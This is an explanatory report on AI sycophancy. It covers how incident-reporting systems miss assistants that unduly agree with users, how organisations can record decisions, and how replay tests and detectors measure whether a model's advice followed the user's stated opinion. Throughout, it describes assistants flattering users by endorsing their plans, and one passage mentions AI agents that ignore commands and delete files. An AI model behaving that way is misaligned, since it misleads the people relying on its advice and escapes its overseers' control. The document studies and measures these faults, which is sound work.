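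Many reporting systems also assume that something happened at a particular time. The draft describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, and its examples include misclassifications, sharp drops in accuracy and system downtime. An assistant that routinely sides with its users isn't deviating from its usual performance. It might still count as malfunctioning if it fell short of a standard its developer had promised in the technical documentation, but a developer that has never stated how often its model agrees unduly has set no such standard. The OECD's wording, which includes "a circumstance," could more easily cover this kind of persistent behavior.

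An incident's dates are hard to establish for the same reason. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the Commission's reporting template includes questions about when an incident started, ended and was detected, but doesn't define these points. The lease problem could have started with the chat, the signing or the first quiet month. It could end when the lease does, or when the developer changes the model. Automated monitoring also falls short, because it mostly detects anomalies and crossed thresholds, and a steady bias produces neither.

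A report also needs a suspected cause. The Commission's template includes the question "What went wrong with the system?" and the director would honestly answer that nothing did. If she reread the chat, she might see how one-sided it was, but she couldn't tell whether it changed her decision. The hospital is more likely to investigate because it has an injured patient, but its investigators will quickly find that the doctor overlooked a reading in his own notes. Since that is enough to explain the injury, they may never open the chat.

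Organizations can't rely on automated monitors to fill this gap. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. They add that when a failure's effects are spread thinly, detection may depend entirely on reports from the people affected. But people usually don't notice when the advice they get is biased, as happened with most of the students in Bo and colleagues' experiment.

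Most cases in public databases come from the press. Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, but five entries on its front page from September 2026 were based on four news stories and a prosecutor's press release. In one case, an AI tool that writes up appointments had added a false claim of psychedelic mushroom use to an Australian patient's record, and the national broadcaster covered her distress. This is the kind of medical error that reaches the database, one where the patient can point to a false sentence in her record. The woman with the torn artery has no such sentence to point to, and may never learn that her doctor consulted an AI.

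### What the OECD monitor recorded about sycophancy

The OECD runs a monitor that searches news coverage for AI incidents and hazards. Two of its entries from 2026 concern undue agreement, but both record news about research.

The OECD's *AI Chatbots' Sycophancy Fuels Harmful Delusions and Mental Health Risks* summarizes coverage of MIT and Stanford studies, which reported that chatbots agree with users excessively and reinforce false beliefs. The entry lists psychological harm and death among the harms and consumers as the affected group. An AI-generated explanation classifies the case as an incident rather than a hazard because empirical studies support the link to harm. The summary refers to suicides in some cases but does not identify any person, date or conversation.

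The OECD's *AI Chatbots Reinforce Harmful Behaviors and Ignore Commands* goes further and combines two unrelated problems: chatbots validate what users have done, even when it was harmful or illegal, and AI agents ignore commands and delete files. The OECD again classifies the entry as an incident, explaining that the effects are "actual" and not merely potential. Yet research of this kind does not always show harm in ordinary life. Cheng and colleagues, for example, did not check whether participants' relationships later suffered.

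Software wrote the summaries and explanations, and the monitor carries a notice that its information does not represent the OECD's official views, so it would be unfair to treat the entries as considered judgments about what an incident is. They do show what a system built on news can pick up. A study of undue agreement leads to a press release and articles, but a director signing a bad lease does not. The second entry lists "Economic/Property" among its harm types, so the monitor has a category for her loss but no way to detect it.

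Counting such entries to see whether the problem is growing would mostly measure how much researchers publish and journalists write about it. Each entry in Damien Charlotin's list of false court citations, by contrast, at least refers to a particular case.

### Reporting fields that could hold these cases

In some ways, the reporting forms suit biased advice better than the definitions do. In 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria for describing an AI incident. According to Sidhu and colleagues, a reporter can say whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and choose more specific categories such as overreliance, intentional misuse and human error. The reporter can also describe failures in the data, the model or the wider system. Other fields cover how people were using the AI, how independently it acted and which groups were affected, including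 businesses.

Both invented cases would fit. The hospital could record the assistant as a contributing factor, select "overreliance", and explain that the reply supported the doctor's diagnosis and left out the reading that contradicted it. The distribution company could do much the same. But "overreliance" describes the user's mistake. If the hospital selected it without an explanation, a reader would conclude that the doctor needed training, and the developer would learn nothing about its model. Undue agreement needs its own entry as a model failure, even when the user also relied too heavily on the model.

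The hospital could borrow parts of other systems. Goals, Methods, and Failures, a classification scheme in the AI Incident Database, marks each suspected cause as "known" or "potential." This would let the hospital name the assistant as a potential cause without claiming to have proved it. Researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology separate harm that has occurred from harm that may yet occur, and count financial loss as harm. They have also proposed recording how often a harm occurs and whether it can be remedied. The Commission's template is less suitable because it focuses on harm to users, and in a hospital the user is the doctor, while the person harmed is the patient.

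None of these fields records what the person thought before asking, which matters most for biased advice. If the report left out the doctor's first diagnosis, the assistant would appear to have suggested a muscle strain when it had actually agreed with the doctor. The developer would then look for a gap in medical knowledge instead of a tendency to side with users. A reporter can include the person's earlier view in a free-text box, but only if they know that it matters.

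### One incident or thousands

Suppose an AI model reviews 10,000 business plans a month. In 2,000 of its replies it sides with the user more than it should, and 50 of those replies change a decision for the worse, at an average cost of $40,000. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the field has not settled whether harm like this, spread from one model across many people or deployments, counts as one incident or many.

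Counting the 50 decisions as separate incidents gives each one a date and a victim, but an experiment could at best estimate that there were about 50, without identifying them among the 2,000. Each loss is also too small to meet a high threshold. Counting all 2,000 replies avoids the need to identify the harmful ones, but 1,950 of them changed no decision for the worse. Treating the model as a single incident gives a loss of $2 million a month and a fairly clear cause, but no obvious date or identifiable victim.

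The choice can determine whether anyone has to report. A $1 million threshold would exclude each of the 50 decisions but include the model. The choice would also affect comparisons between developers, since a company that filed one report for its whole model would look safer than one that filed 50.

The EU's rules consider scale, but the European Commission's draft uses it to restrict reporting. Infringements of fundamental rights are reportable only if they interfere with those rights significantly and on a large scale. The Act also recognizes a "widespread infringement," which harms people's collective interests across several countries, but the draft requires it to qualify as a serious incident as well. A large number of small harms is therefore not enough to make a serious incident.

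Incidents are easier to count when a fault begins and ends with one version of a model. OpenAI's GPT-4o update had a release date and a withdrawal date, so it makes sense to count it as one incident, however many conversations it affected. A mild tendency that persists through several versions has no such boundaries.

A partial solution would be to record the model's general tendency as a "hazard", to use the OECD's term, and each decision that someone can trace to it as an incident linked to that hazard. The AI Incident Database already groups several reports under one incident, and by September 2026 its numbering had reached 1697 for incidents and 7977 for reports. A further level above the incident could link the hospital and warehouse cases to the same fault in the same model, though it would not reveal decisions that nobody had traced.

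### How much to report

Regulators have good reasons to set high thresholds. The European Commission argues in its draft that without a focus on serious incidents, authorities would receive a flow of information that requires no action. AI advisors affirmed the participant's plan in most of Maier and colleagues' chats, so a duty to report agreement would probably cover most conversations. A duty limited to *undue* agreement would require someone to judge each reply against the evidence, often before anyone knew whether the user was right. Reviewers who must read thousands of harmless reports may miss the important ones.

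Legal certainty also favors limiting reports to clear-cut events. A company that has 15 days to report needs to know when the clock starts. A death or a stolen model makes that reasonably clear, but two careful lawyers could disagree indefinitely about whether a "somewhat too encouraging" reply starts it. Hoefer points out that a candid account of what failed, and of what engineers knew at the time, could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next failure. Given that legal risk, a vague duty to report would encourage companies to write as little as possible.

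One argument for wider reporting is that high thresholds hide harms that look insignificant one at a time but become severe in aggregate. Sidhu and colleagues describe such harms, and biased advice could easily be one of them. They also note that mature high-risk industries routinely monitor near misses, while AI has no widely adopted equivalent. Some researchers would make reporting mandatory for near misses and for all incidents, whatever their severity. A regulator that hears only about disasters learns about a common fault after it has caused one, and may never hear about a fault that causes only modest losses.

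For biased advice, the arguments against a wide legal duty to report individual cases seem stronger. The people who would have to report usually don't know that they have anything to report, and a broader definition of an incident would not change that. A regulator could instead require developers to measure a rate, such as how often a model's recommendation changes when the user's stated opinion does. This would not require identifying victims, and it would distinguish a model that misleads one user in a hundred from one that misleads one in five. None of the incident rules described here calls for such a figure.

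The arguments for narrow thresholds are also much weaker inside an organization. A hospital that keeps its own records faces no 15-day deadline and can choose how many cases to examine, although it still has to consider privacy and who might later demand to see the records. It doesn't have to prove that the assistant caused an injury before asking why the reply left out a blood pressure reading. The distribution company could likewise record that its assistant never mentioned overflow space, even if the new building fills up.

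## Recording a decision so that the effect of advice can be measured

The company can only note what its assistant left out if someone saved the conversation. Even then, the conversation would not reliably show what the director thought before she opened it. A decision record therefore starts before the chat and ends months later, when the company can compare the result with what she expected. For the lease, it might look like this:

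| When | Field | The director's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Before the chat | Initial leaning | Sign the five-year lease |
| | Confidence | 70 percent sure that leasing will turn out better than not leasing |
| | Options considered | Lease; stay put |
| During the chat | Full conversation | Her messages, the attached plan and every reply |
| | Model version | Product, version and time of each reply |
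| | System prompt and memory | The company's instructions; a stored note that she proposed the site in March |
| After the chat | Final choice and confidence | Sign the lease; 90 percent sure |
| | Options considered | Lease; stay put |
| | Reasons | Growth forecast; the assistant found no problem with the plan |
| | Date for checking the result | One year after opening: space in use each week, compared with the forecast |

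### Before the chat

If the director records her initial leaning, a reviewer can tell advice that changed her mind from advice that confirmed what she already thought. She should write it somewhere the assistant can't read. Many workplace assistants can search company files, so a leaning stored there could reach the model even if she worded her question neutrally.

A percentage is more useful than "fairly confident" because the company can check it later. If its managers are 90 percent sure of 50 decisions and only 30 turn out well, they are overconfident. The outcome of one lease can't show this, because someone who is rightly 90 percent sure will still be wrong one time in ten.

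The two lists of options help a reviewer find omissions. Overflow space appears in neither of the director's lists, so she probably never considered it. If it had been in the first list but not the second, a reviewer could look for the point in the chat where she dropped it.

### The conversation and its settings

The record needs the full text of the chat, because a summary can't show that overflow space never came up. It also needs the attachments, because they show which mistake the assistant made. If the plan included monthly volumes, the assistant had data showing the ten-week pattern and failed to mention it. If the plan gave only annual totals, the assistant should have asked for more detail.

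Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, set out what investigators need after something goes wrong. They wrote about agents, which act through software tools as well as answering questions, but most of their list also applies to a chat assistant. They want logs to include:

- the system prompt and the user's messages;
- outside material the model received, such as web pages;
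- the model's written reasoning, where it produces any;
- its replies and actions;
- times and identifiers that link these entries together.

They would also have incident reports include the exact model and system version, and settings such as temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary between runs. Without these details, the company could not rerun the director's question under the same conditions. Developers should also log changes to each version so that investigators can check whether a recent update caused the problem.

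Memory needs its own entry because it can reveal a preference that the question doesn't. The stored note that the director proposed the site could have biased the reply even if she had asked only for "the pros and cons of a second warehouse." Ezell and colleagues include stored personal data among the details investigators may need about an agent's tools.

The company may not be able to see all of this, particularly if it buys the assistant from another firm. It can still save the conversation's ID number, which OpenAI, for example, can use to find its logs when a customer reports a problem. But Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic's default in 2025 was to keep inputs and outputs for only 30 days, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements to store nothing. The first quiet month in the new warehouse might come long after that, so the company should keep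 its own copy of the conversation.

No item on Ezell and colleagues' list would record what the user thought before typing the first message. They designed the list to explain what an AI system did, but the company also wants to know how the advice affected the director.

### After the chat

In her reasons, the director says which parts of the reply she relied on. A reason like "The assistant found no problem with the plan" is worth following up, because anyone who gives it is treating the absence of criticism as evidence. Her reasons are weak evidence of what influenced her, since people can miss a chatbot's bias, as most of the students in Bo and colleagues' study did.

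Setting a date for checking the result gives her a better basis for deciding how much to trust the assistant. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) describes how people who aren't told who was right can judge an adviser by how often it agrees with them. This works fairly well if the two form their opinions independently and the person is usually right, because a more accurate adviser will then agree more often. It fails if the assistant adopts the user's opinion, because it could then earn her trust by agreeing with everything.

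She should choose both the measure and the date before she knows the outcome. Otherwise, if the building is half empty, whoever checks could call the empty space "room for growth" instead of a poor result.

### How far the advice moved her estimate

The director must also decide how much space to lease. Her first estimate is 12,000 square meters, the assistant suggests 8,000, and she settles on 9,000. Her weight of advice is:

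(final − initial) ÷ (advice − initial) = (9,000 − 12,000) ÷ (8,000 − 12,000) = 0.75

She moved three quarters of the way to the assistant's figure, so her weight on the advice was 0.75. A weight of 0 would mean that she didn't move, and 1 that she adopted its figure. For comparison, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports a study in which 69 people made forecasts as if they were city managers. Their overall weight was 0.65 for advice labeled as coming from the city's AI system, and 0.55 for advice labeled as coming from a personal AI or a human expert. The margins of error were wide enough that the true weights may not differ.

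The measure becomes erratic when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the assistant had suggested 11,900 square meters and the director had chosen 11,500 after remeasuring her shelving, the weight would be 5, although the advice had little to do with her choice. Researchers often treat any weight above 1 as 1 and any below 0 as 0. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* instead fitted a single weight to many forecasts, which gives little influence to cases where the advice and the first estimate nearly matched.

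Signing a lease is a yes-or-no choice, so there is no distance between answers to measure. For such choices, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the switch fraction, which is how often people change their first answer to the AI's.

### When the assistant simply agrees

If the assistant also gives 12,000 square meters, the weight of advice is undefined because its denominator, the advice minus the first estimate, is zero. The switch fraction can't count this case either, because nobody can switch to an answer they already hold. Both measures therefore leave out pure agreement, the case that matters most here. An organization could report an average weight of 0.4 without noticing that the figure excludes half of its assistant's replies.

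In an experiment on two-option decisions, *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) showed people the AI's advice only when it differed from their first choice. Nobody in a trial run with ten students had changed a decision that the advice confirmed, so showing confirming advice seemed redundant. Leaving it out makes sense in a study of when people switch, but confirming advice can also affect a person who doesn't switch.

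*Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) reports such an effect with advice that people believed came from another person. In the first experiment, 27 students estimated the distances between European capitals, saw an adviser's figure and then estimated again. The researchers had secretly generated the advice by raising or lowering each student's own estimate by 5 to 75 percent. When the advice was closest to their own estimate, students kept that estimate about 80 percent of the time, but their confidence rose the most. Once the advice was about 35 to 40 percent away, it no longer detectably raised their confidence.

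AI advice seems to work in much the same way. *What's the Difference?* (2026) cites research in which people became more certain after AI advice that agreed with their first judgment than after advice that didn't.

So the record needs the director's confidence before and after the chat. If she was 70 percent sure of her estimate of 12,000 square meters before the chat and 90 percent sure after the assistant agreed, the advice may have had a large effect even though her estimate didn't change. Recording confidence adds only one short question, which experiments such as *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) routinely include.

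The director would have good reason to feel surer if a consultant who had never heard her figure also arrived at 12,000. But Soll, Palley and Rader (2022), in *The Bad Thing About Good Advice*, warn that people are usually overconfident already, so advice that agrees with them can make them more overconfident without making their estimates more accurate. They found this even with good advisers.

### Decisions made without the assistant

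A weight of 0.75 doesn't prove that the assistant caused the whole change. The director might have lowered her estimate anyway after a night's sleep or a call to the landlord. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* acknowledges the same limit, because it compared people's forecasts before and after advice without a group that received none. To separate the effect of the advice from second thoughts, the company needs some decisions that people make without AI.

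A company can't simply use decisions for which people chose not to consult the assistant as its comparison group. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), 200 people had four opportunities to request AI advice. Those who were less sure of themselves and more confident in the AI were more likely to ask. Managers who skip the assistant may therefore have already made up their minds. They would seldom change course with or without it, so the company could wrongly conclude that the assistant makes people more open-minded. There may also be too few of these managers for a comparison, since only 16 of the 200 participants never asked for advice.

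The company should therefore choose at random which decisions are made without AI, as Conlon and Schwardmann did with their tasks. Everyone would still record an initial leaning and a final choice, with about the same time between them.

Suppose people change their minds in 30 percent of decisions without AI, and the company wants to be able to detect a fall to 20 percent with it. It accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm in either direction if the assistant has no effect, and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a real fall of this size. Statisticians represent those two choices with the numbers 1.96 and 0.84. The number of decisions needed in each group is then approximately:

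(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290

That is 580 decisions in all, which would take a company that records ten a month nearly five years. Detecting a smaller fall, from 30 to 25 percent, would take about 1,250 decisions in each group, while a fall from 30 to 10 percent would take about 60. Most organizations can't run this test on warehouse leases, but a distributor could run it on the hundreds of smaller decisions it makes about stock levels, delivery routes and temporary staff. The results might not apply to leases, but they would come from the same assistant and some of the same people.

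Managers may object to losing a tool that could help them, so the company could delay the advice instead of withholding it. For half of the decisions, chosen at random, the manager would follow the usual process without AI and record a choice, which the assistant would then review before anyone acted on it. The company could still compare choices made with and without advice, though managers who know that a review is coming may think less carefully the first time. Some may also consult a chatbot on their own phones, which would make the two groups look more alike than they should.

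If people changed their minds less often, that would show that the assistant keeps them closer to their initial leanings. To find out whether their decisions were also worse, the company would have to compare how the decisions in each group turned out.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act has two main logging rules, which will take effect in December 2027 at the earliest. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, so that people can trace how they operated. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, an employer that uses such a system must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly on data protection, provide otherwise. The EU postponed both rules along with the others for high-risk systems, and the law firm Cooley gives the late arrival of technical standards as the main reason. According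 to *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026), a draft European standard on logging was open for public comment until 20 August 2026.

Reviewing warehouse plans isn't a high-risk use, so the distribution company won't have to log these conversations even after the rules take effect. Keeping logs for six months would also be too short, because the company plans to check the result of its decision after a year.

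Even where the rules apply, a compliant log may omit what a reviewer needs. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a record can meet the logging requirement and still fail to show that people could oversee the system effectively. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* proposes adding entries about the people involved, including when someone checked the AI's work and who made the final decision. These entries would help the hospital show that the doctor was responsible for the diagnosis. But they don't include the diagnosis he made before consulting the assistant, so the hospital would have to add that field itself.

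### Objections to keeping records

The most obvious objection to recording decisions is the time it takes. Technical setup can be quick. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that installed a logging tool for its AI workflows in about 32 person-hours over two working days. Filling in the forms is ongoing work. If 40 managers each record two decisions a month, at five minutes per decision, they would spend just under seven hours a month in total. Checking the results will probably take longer, and busy people are likely to skip it unless it is part of someone's job.

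Employees may also see the record as surveillance, with some reason, because it shows how often each manager was wrong, how sure they were and how much they relied on a chatbot. If those figures affected promotions, managers would soon start recording whatever leaning looked best. The company should commit in writing not to use the records for promotions, and let only a small review team see individual records. The AI Act will require employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, and it would be sensible to do the same here even if no law requires it.

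Recording chats also raises privacy concerns for the people mentioned in them. The doctor's conversation contains a patient's symptoms, and the director's plan may name customers and employees. Sidhu and colleagues recommend obtaining users' informed consent or anonymizing the data, but warn that attackers can sometimes identify people from data that looks anonymous. Removing the director's name would do little to hide who the director is, since everyone at the company knows who proposed the second warehouse. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends limiting what logs can be used for, who can see them and how long they are kept, and providing a way to extract only the evidence that a dispute requires. However, a reviewer may later need a detail that the company deleted.

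Lawyers may worry that the record will end up in court. A patient's lawyer could use an entry showing that the doctor was "95 percent sure" of a muscle strain. Ezell and colleagues say that uncertainty about liability and data protection can discourage organizations from documenting incidents fully. No record-keeping policy can remove the legal risk, but the chat may exist even if nobody fills in a form, and a record made at the time can also show that a person considered the alternatives carefully. The company should agree with its lawyers on what to keep, and for how long, before any dispute arises. Entries should describe what people thought and did, not who was to blame.

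The form may create the leaning it is supposed to record, and this is the hardest objection to answer. A manager with no opinion may invent one to fill in the field, then feel obliged to defend it or mention it to the assistant. Bo and colleagues deliberately had students start from their own written theories, and a form could accidentally make managers do the same.

A "no leaning yet" option and a box for people who have already discussed the decision with an AI would help. Sidhu and colleagues suggest that incident reports mark each answer as known, estimated or unknown, and the form could use the same labels for a leaning that someone reconstructed after the chat. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, people's first forecast counted for a quarter of their score, which gave them a reason to take it seriously. An employer can't easily do that, but it can ask for one sentence explaining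 the leaning, which makes a careless answer a little harder to give. It could also leave the question about leaning out of some records at random to see whether asking it changes people's final choices.

### Recording only decisions above a set stake

Most of these costs grow with the number of records, so the company should not record every question someone asks a chatbot. It could require a full record only when a decision commits more than $100,000, would be hard to reverse or could affect someone's safety. The amount should cover the whole commitment, so a five-year lease at $15,000 a month counts as $900,000. Ezell and colleagues similarly suggest keeping logs for longer where incidents are more likely or could be more severe, such as when an agent helps users make financial decisions.

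The company could rank last year's decisions by size and set the threshold at the lowest size that still lets the review team read every record. If that produces four records a month, the team can examine individual cases but will have far too few to compare with decisions made without AI. That comparison needs a separate, shorter form for frequent, low-stakes decisions, which records only the person's initial leaning, their final choice, their confidence at both points, and whether they used the assistant.

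A threshold also hides small losses that add up, and managers may split a purchase in two to stay below it. The company could select one in 50 smaller decisions at random for a full record. It would have to select them before the manager opens the chat, since the manager's initial leaning is hard to recover afterward.

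## Replaying a question to test whether the AI followed the user's opinion

With a decision record, the company can ask its assistant the director's question again without her opinion in it. If the assistant now usually advises against the lease, her opinion probably swayed the original reply. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) point out in *SWAY* that calling a reply sycophantic is a causal claim. It means that the same model, given the same facts, would have answered differently if the user had taken another view. The company can check this fairly well by generating more replies, since the original reply alone doesn't show how the model would have answered otherwise.

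### How to run the test

The company first restores the model version, settings, system prompt and attachments from the record. It then takes these steps:

1. Delete the sentence in which the director says she is about to go ahead, and ask the question 30 times, each time in a new chat.
2. Put her sentence back and ask 30 more times.
3. Reverse the sentence, so that she is about to turn the lease down, and ask another 30 times.
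4. Shuffle the 90 replies and have someone who can't see the questions mark whether each one favors the lease, using a rule written beforehand.
5. Compare the three shares.

Deleting one sentence may not make the question neutral. The attached plan is written in favor of the lease, and the assistant's memory includes a note that she proposed the site. If both stay in, the assistant can still infer what she wants, and the test will understate the effect of her opinion. The company could replace the plan with the raw figures from it and leave the note out of all three versions. This would better isolate the effect of her opinion, but it would also make the replay less like her actual conversation.

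Everything else should stay exactly the same. Huang and Zhang (2026) made their comparisons this way in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, deleting only the user's line from a stored transcript. The reversed sentence should also sound as certain as the original, because Bhalla and Gligorić found that models generally shifted further when users sounded more certain.

Replaying the question with the user's opinion reversed helps distinguish a model that follows the user from one that gives the same answer regardless. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) found that a small Llama model agreed 90 percent of the time with users who said that books are better than movies. It disagreed about as often with users who said the opposite, so its agreement reflected a preference for books rather than sycophancy. But on seven of the 25 topics, including cats versus dogs and tea versus coffee,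 it mostly agreed with users whichever side they took.

The answer format can also affect the result. When Huang and Zhang asked models for a yes or no, pressure from the user often pushed them toward "no", whichever way the question was phrased. It's safer to let the assistant write its full review and end with its recommendation on a line in a fixed format.

### Contrastive Anchor Probing

In *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind, which they call Contrastive Anchor Probing, on 17 models. They wrote 600 everyday topics, each with two defensible sides, covering 12 areas such as personal finance, diet and the workplace, with 50 topics in each area.

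For each topic, the researchers asked a model 30 times whether the choice was good or bad, and required it to start with a verdict. If at least 80 percent of the replies agreed, that verdict was the model's "anchor". Otherwise they dropped the topic for that model, since a later change might be ordinary variation. They then opened a new chat in which the user stated the opposite preference, with a phrase such as "I would like to try" and no supporting argument, and collected another 30 replies. Another AI model classified the stance of each reply. Finally, they repeated the neutral check and dropped any topic whose majority verdict had changed.

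About 95 percent of the model-topic combinations passed, which left 290,460 replies. The share of replies that abandoned the anchor for the user's preference ranged from 5.3 percent for Gemini 3 Flash to 55.7 percent for Mistral 7B, a small open model. None of the eight closed models exceeded 17.5 percent, and more capable models generally reversed less often. Across all models, 32 percent of replies about the workplace reversed, compared with 13 percent of those about health.

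These rates could understate the problem for a decision like the lease, because the 80 percent rule leaves out close calls. Huang and Zhang measured how a fairly confident opposing opinion changed eleven models' moral judgments. The effect was about 40 percentage points larger where a model's own answers had been divided than where all 21 answers agreed, though some unanimous verdicts also flipped. Jiang and colleagues also counted only complete reversals, so they would have missed an assistant that kept its verdict but dropped its warnings.

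### Trying to detect agreement from the reply alone

A replay takes effort, but the detectors Jiang and colleagues tested could not reliably recognize a swayed reply without one. The 14 detectors saw only the reply, not the user's question or the model's neutral answer. The test measured how often a detector scored a randomly chosen reversed reply higher than a randomly chosen steady one, which guessing would achieve 50 percent of the time. The best detector averaged 70 percent, and two general-purpose language models acting as judges averaged 59 and 54 percent. For replies from GPT-5.6 Luna, the detectors did little better than guessing.

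Detectors trained on one family of models did worse on others, averaging 66.7 percent on the family they were trained on and 59.5 percent on the rest. Training on several families at once helped considerably. The best version reached 87 percent on an open family it had not seen, and 79 percent on GPT models after training only on open models.

Better detectors are likely, because the two judges were small models and the researchers had made the task harder by telling the models being judged not to mention the user's preference. But no detector could distinguish two identical replies, only one of which was swayed by the director's opinion. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) gives an example of a model listing only the arguments for one side of a dilemma. A reader can see that the list is one-sided but can't tell whether the user's opinion caused this. Replaying the question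 to find out takes 90 replies and an afternoon of scoring, which seems reasonable for a $900,000 lease.

### The warehouse case in numbers

Suppose the company runs the test and gets these invented results:

| What the director says | Replies favoring the lease | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about her preference | 4 of 30 | 13 percent |
| She is about to sign | 19 of 30 | 63 percent |
| She is about to turn it down | 2 of 30 | 7 percent |

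Without her opinion, 26 of the 30 replies advised against the lease. That is 87 percent, enough to pass Jiang and colleagues' 80 percent rule. Stating her preference raised support for the lease by 50 percentage points. The 95 percent interval around that figure is approximately:

(0.63 − 0.13) ± 1.96 × √(0.63 × 0.37 ÷ 30 + 0.13 × 0.87 ÷ 30) ≈ 0.50 ± 0.21

The true shift is therefore probably between 29 and 71 points. The difference between four replies and two could easily be chance, but the reversed version still makes it unlikely that the assistant becomes more favorable to the lease whenever she expresses any opinion.

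Asking each version only once would have been far less reliable. With these shares, a single pair of replies would have a 55 percent chance of showing the assistant opposing the lease when the question was neutral and favoring it when the director did, and a 5 percent chance of showing the opposite.

The company can also estimate how many of the favorable replies were due to her opinion. It would expect about four favorable replies in 30 without it, and it got 19 with it. The excess share is:

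(19 − 4) ÷ 19 = 15 ÷ 19 ≈ 0.79

Epidemiologists make the same calculation to estimate what share of lung cancer among smokers is due to smoking. By this calculation, about 79 percent of the favorable replies would not have been favorable if the director had not stated her preference. If the original reply was a typical favorable one, there is about a 79 percent chance that her opinion caused the approval.

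That conclusion depends on the replay matching the original conditions and on the versions differing only in her opinion. The calculation also assumes that her opinion never turned the assistant against the lease. If it sometimes did, 79 percent is too low. For example, if her opinion would have turned two of the four neutral approvals into warnings, only two of the 19 favorable replies would have been favorable without it, and the excess share would be 17 ÷ 19, or 89 percent.

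The bigger uncertainty comes from the small number of runs. The 95 percent interval for the excess share is about 45 to 92 percent, so the company shouldn't report "79 percent" without the interval. The figure also applies only to the AI's reply. The director might have signed the lease even after a critical review.

### When an opinion should change the answer

The neutral version should keep the director's priorities and remove the conclusion she drew from them. If she writes that she would rather pay for empty space than turn away an order in autumn, the assistant should give that weight, because it is a fact about what the company wants. "I'm about to sign" should be removed because it only reveals her conclusion.

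This distinction also makes some of Jiang and colleagues' reversals hard to judge. They count every reversal as sycophancy because the user has supplied no relevant information. But if someone asks whether moving to the countryside is a good idea and adds that they would like to try it, their wish is surely relevant. The researchers suspect that models change their answers to match the user's opinion more often when a topic sounds personal.

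An opinion can also be evidence. *Pander Score* (2026) gives the example of a patient who believes a doctor's diagnosis, which nobody would call sycophancy, and it excludes test questions in which the user's statement adds new evidence. The company can't exclude such questions, because the director knows the business and her confidence should be given some weight.

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, deal with this by adding a version in which somebody else holds the opinion. They ask a model for the probability of an outcome in three ways: with no opinion, with a named third party who believes the outcome will occur, and with the user believing it. They treat the shift caused by the third party's opinion as a response to information. Any further shift when the same opinion belongs to the user is the sycophantic part. They measure it in log odds:

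user effect = ln(p_user ÷ (1 − p_user)) − ln(p_other ÷ (1 − p_other))

The company could apply the idea by running a version in which a colleague with similar experience, rather than the director, is about to sign. If 9 of 30 replies then favored the lease, the user effect would be ln(19 ÷ 11) − ln(9 ÷ 21), or about 1.39. The whole shift from the neutral version is 2.42, so a little under 60 percent of it would be due to the opinion being the user's own.

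Results differed greatly among the models that Atwell and colleagues tested. For GPT-4o mini, the total shift was 0.40, and a third party's opinion alone produced 0.32 of it. For the smallest Llama model, the total was 1.16, and nearly all of it appeared only when the opinion was the user's. A test without the third party would have counted both shifts entirely as sycophancy. Including the third party may instead understate sycophancy, because a user who mentions only a supportive third party may be hinting at their own view.

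Atwell and colleagues have a second measure, which checks whether a model's answer fits its own estimates. They ask it how likely an outcome X is, and how likely some evidence E would be if X were true and if X were false. Bayes' rule then gives the probability the model should state after seeing the evidence:

P(X | E) = P(E | X) × P(X) ÷ [P(E | X) × P(X) + P(E | not X) × P(not X)]

Suppose the assistant puts the chance that the new building will be full all year at 30 percent. It estimates the chance of two years of growth at 80 percent if the building will fill and 40 percent if it won't. After seeing the growth figures, it should raise its estimate that the building will be full to 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.28), or 46 percent. If it answers 46 percent when the question is worded neutrally and 70 percent once the director has stated her view, nothing in its estimates supports the extra 24 points.

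In the experiments, user opinions generally increased the error of models that had overreacted to evidence. They often reduced the error of models that had underreacted, but only by accident. An assistant can therefore end up closer to the right answer because it followed the user's opinion.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that whether a model was right to change its answer depends on the support it had at the time, since good evidence can point to a wrong answer and an unsupported claim can turn out to be true. This is a reason to judge the reply without waiting for the outcome.

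They also question whether models agree with users in order to please them. Four frontier models followed a false claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, but even more often when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert. Telling a model that only a private grader would see its answer made little difference. The models may instead give users' claims too much weight, which would be just as bad for the director.

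### Variants for other kinds of biased advice

The company can use the same method to test for other faults, most simply by changing the order of the options instead of the opinion. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), AI agents chose between two software tools with neutral descriptions. OpenAI and DeepSeek models picked the first one listed in 80 to 97 percent of trials, while Claude picked it in 21 percent. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that models favored early options more as lists grew longer. If the director's plan lists the lease first, half the runs should list it last.

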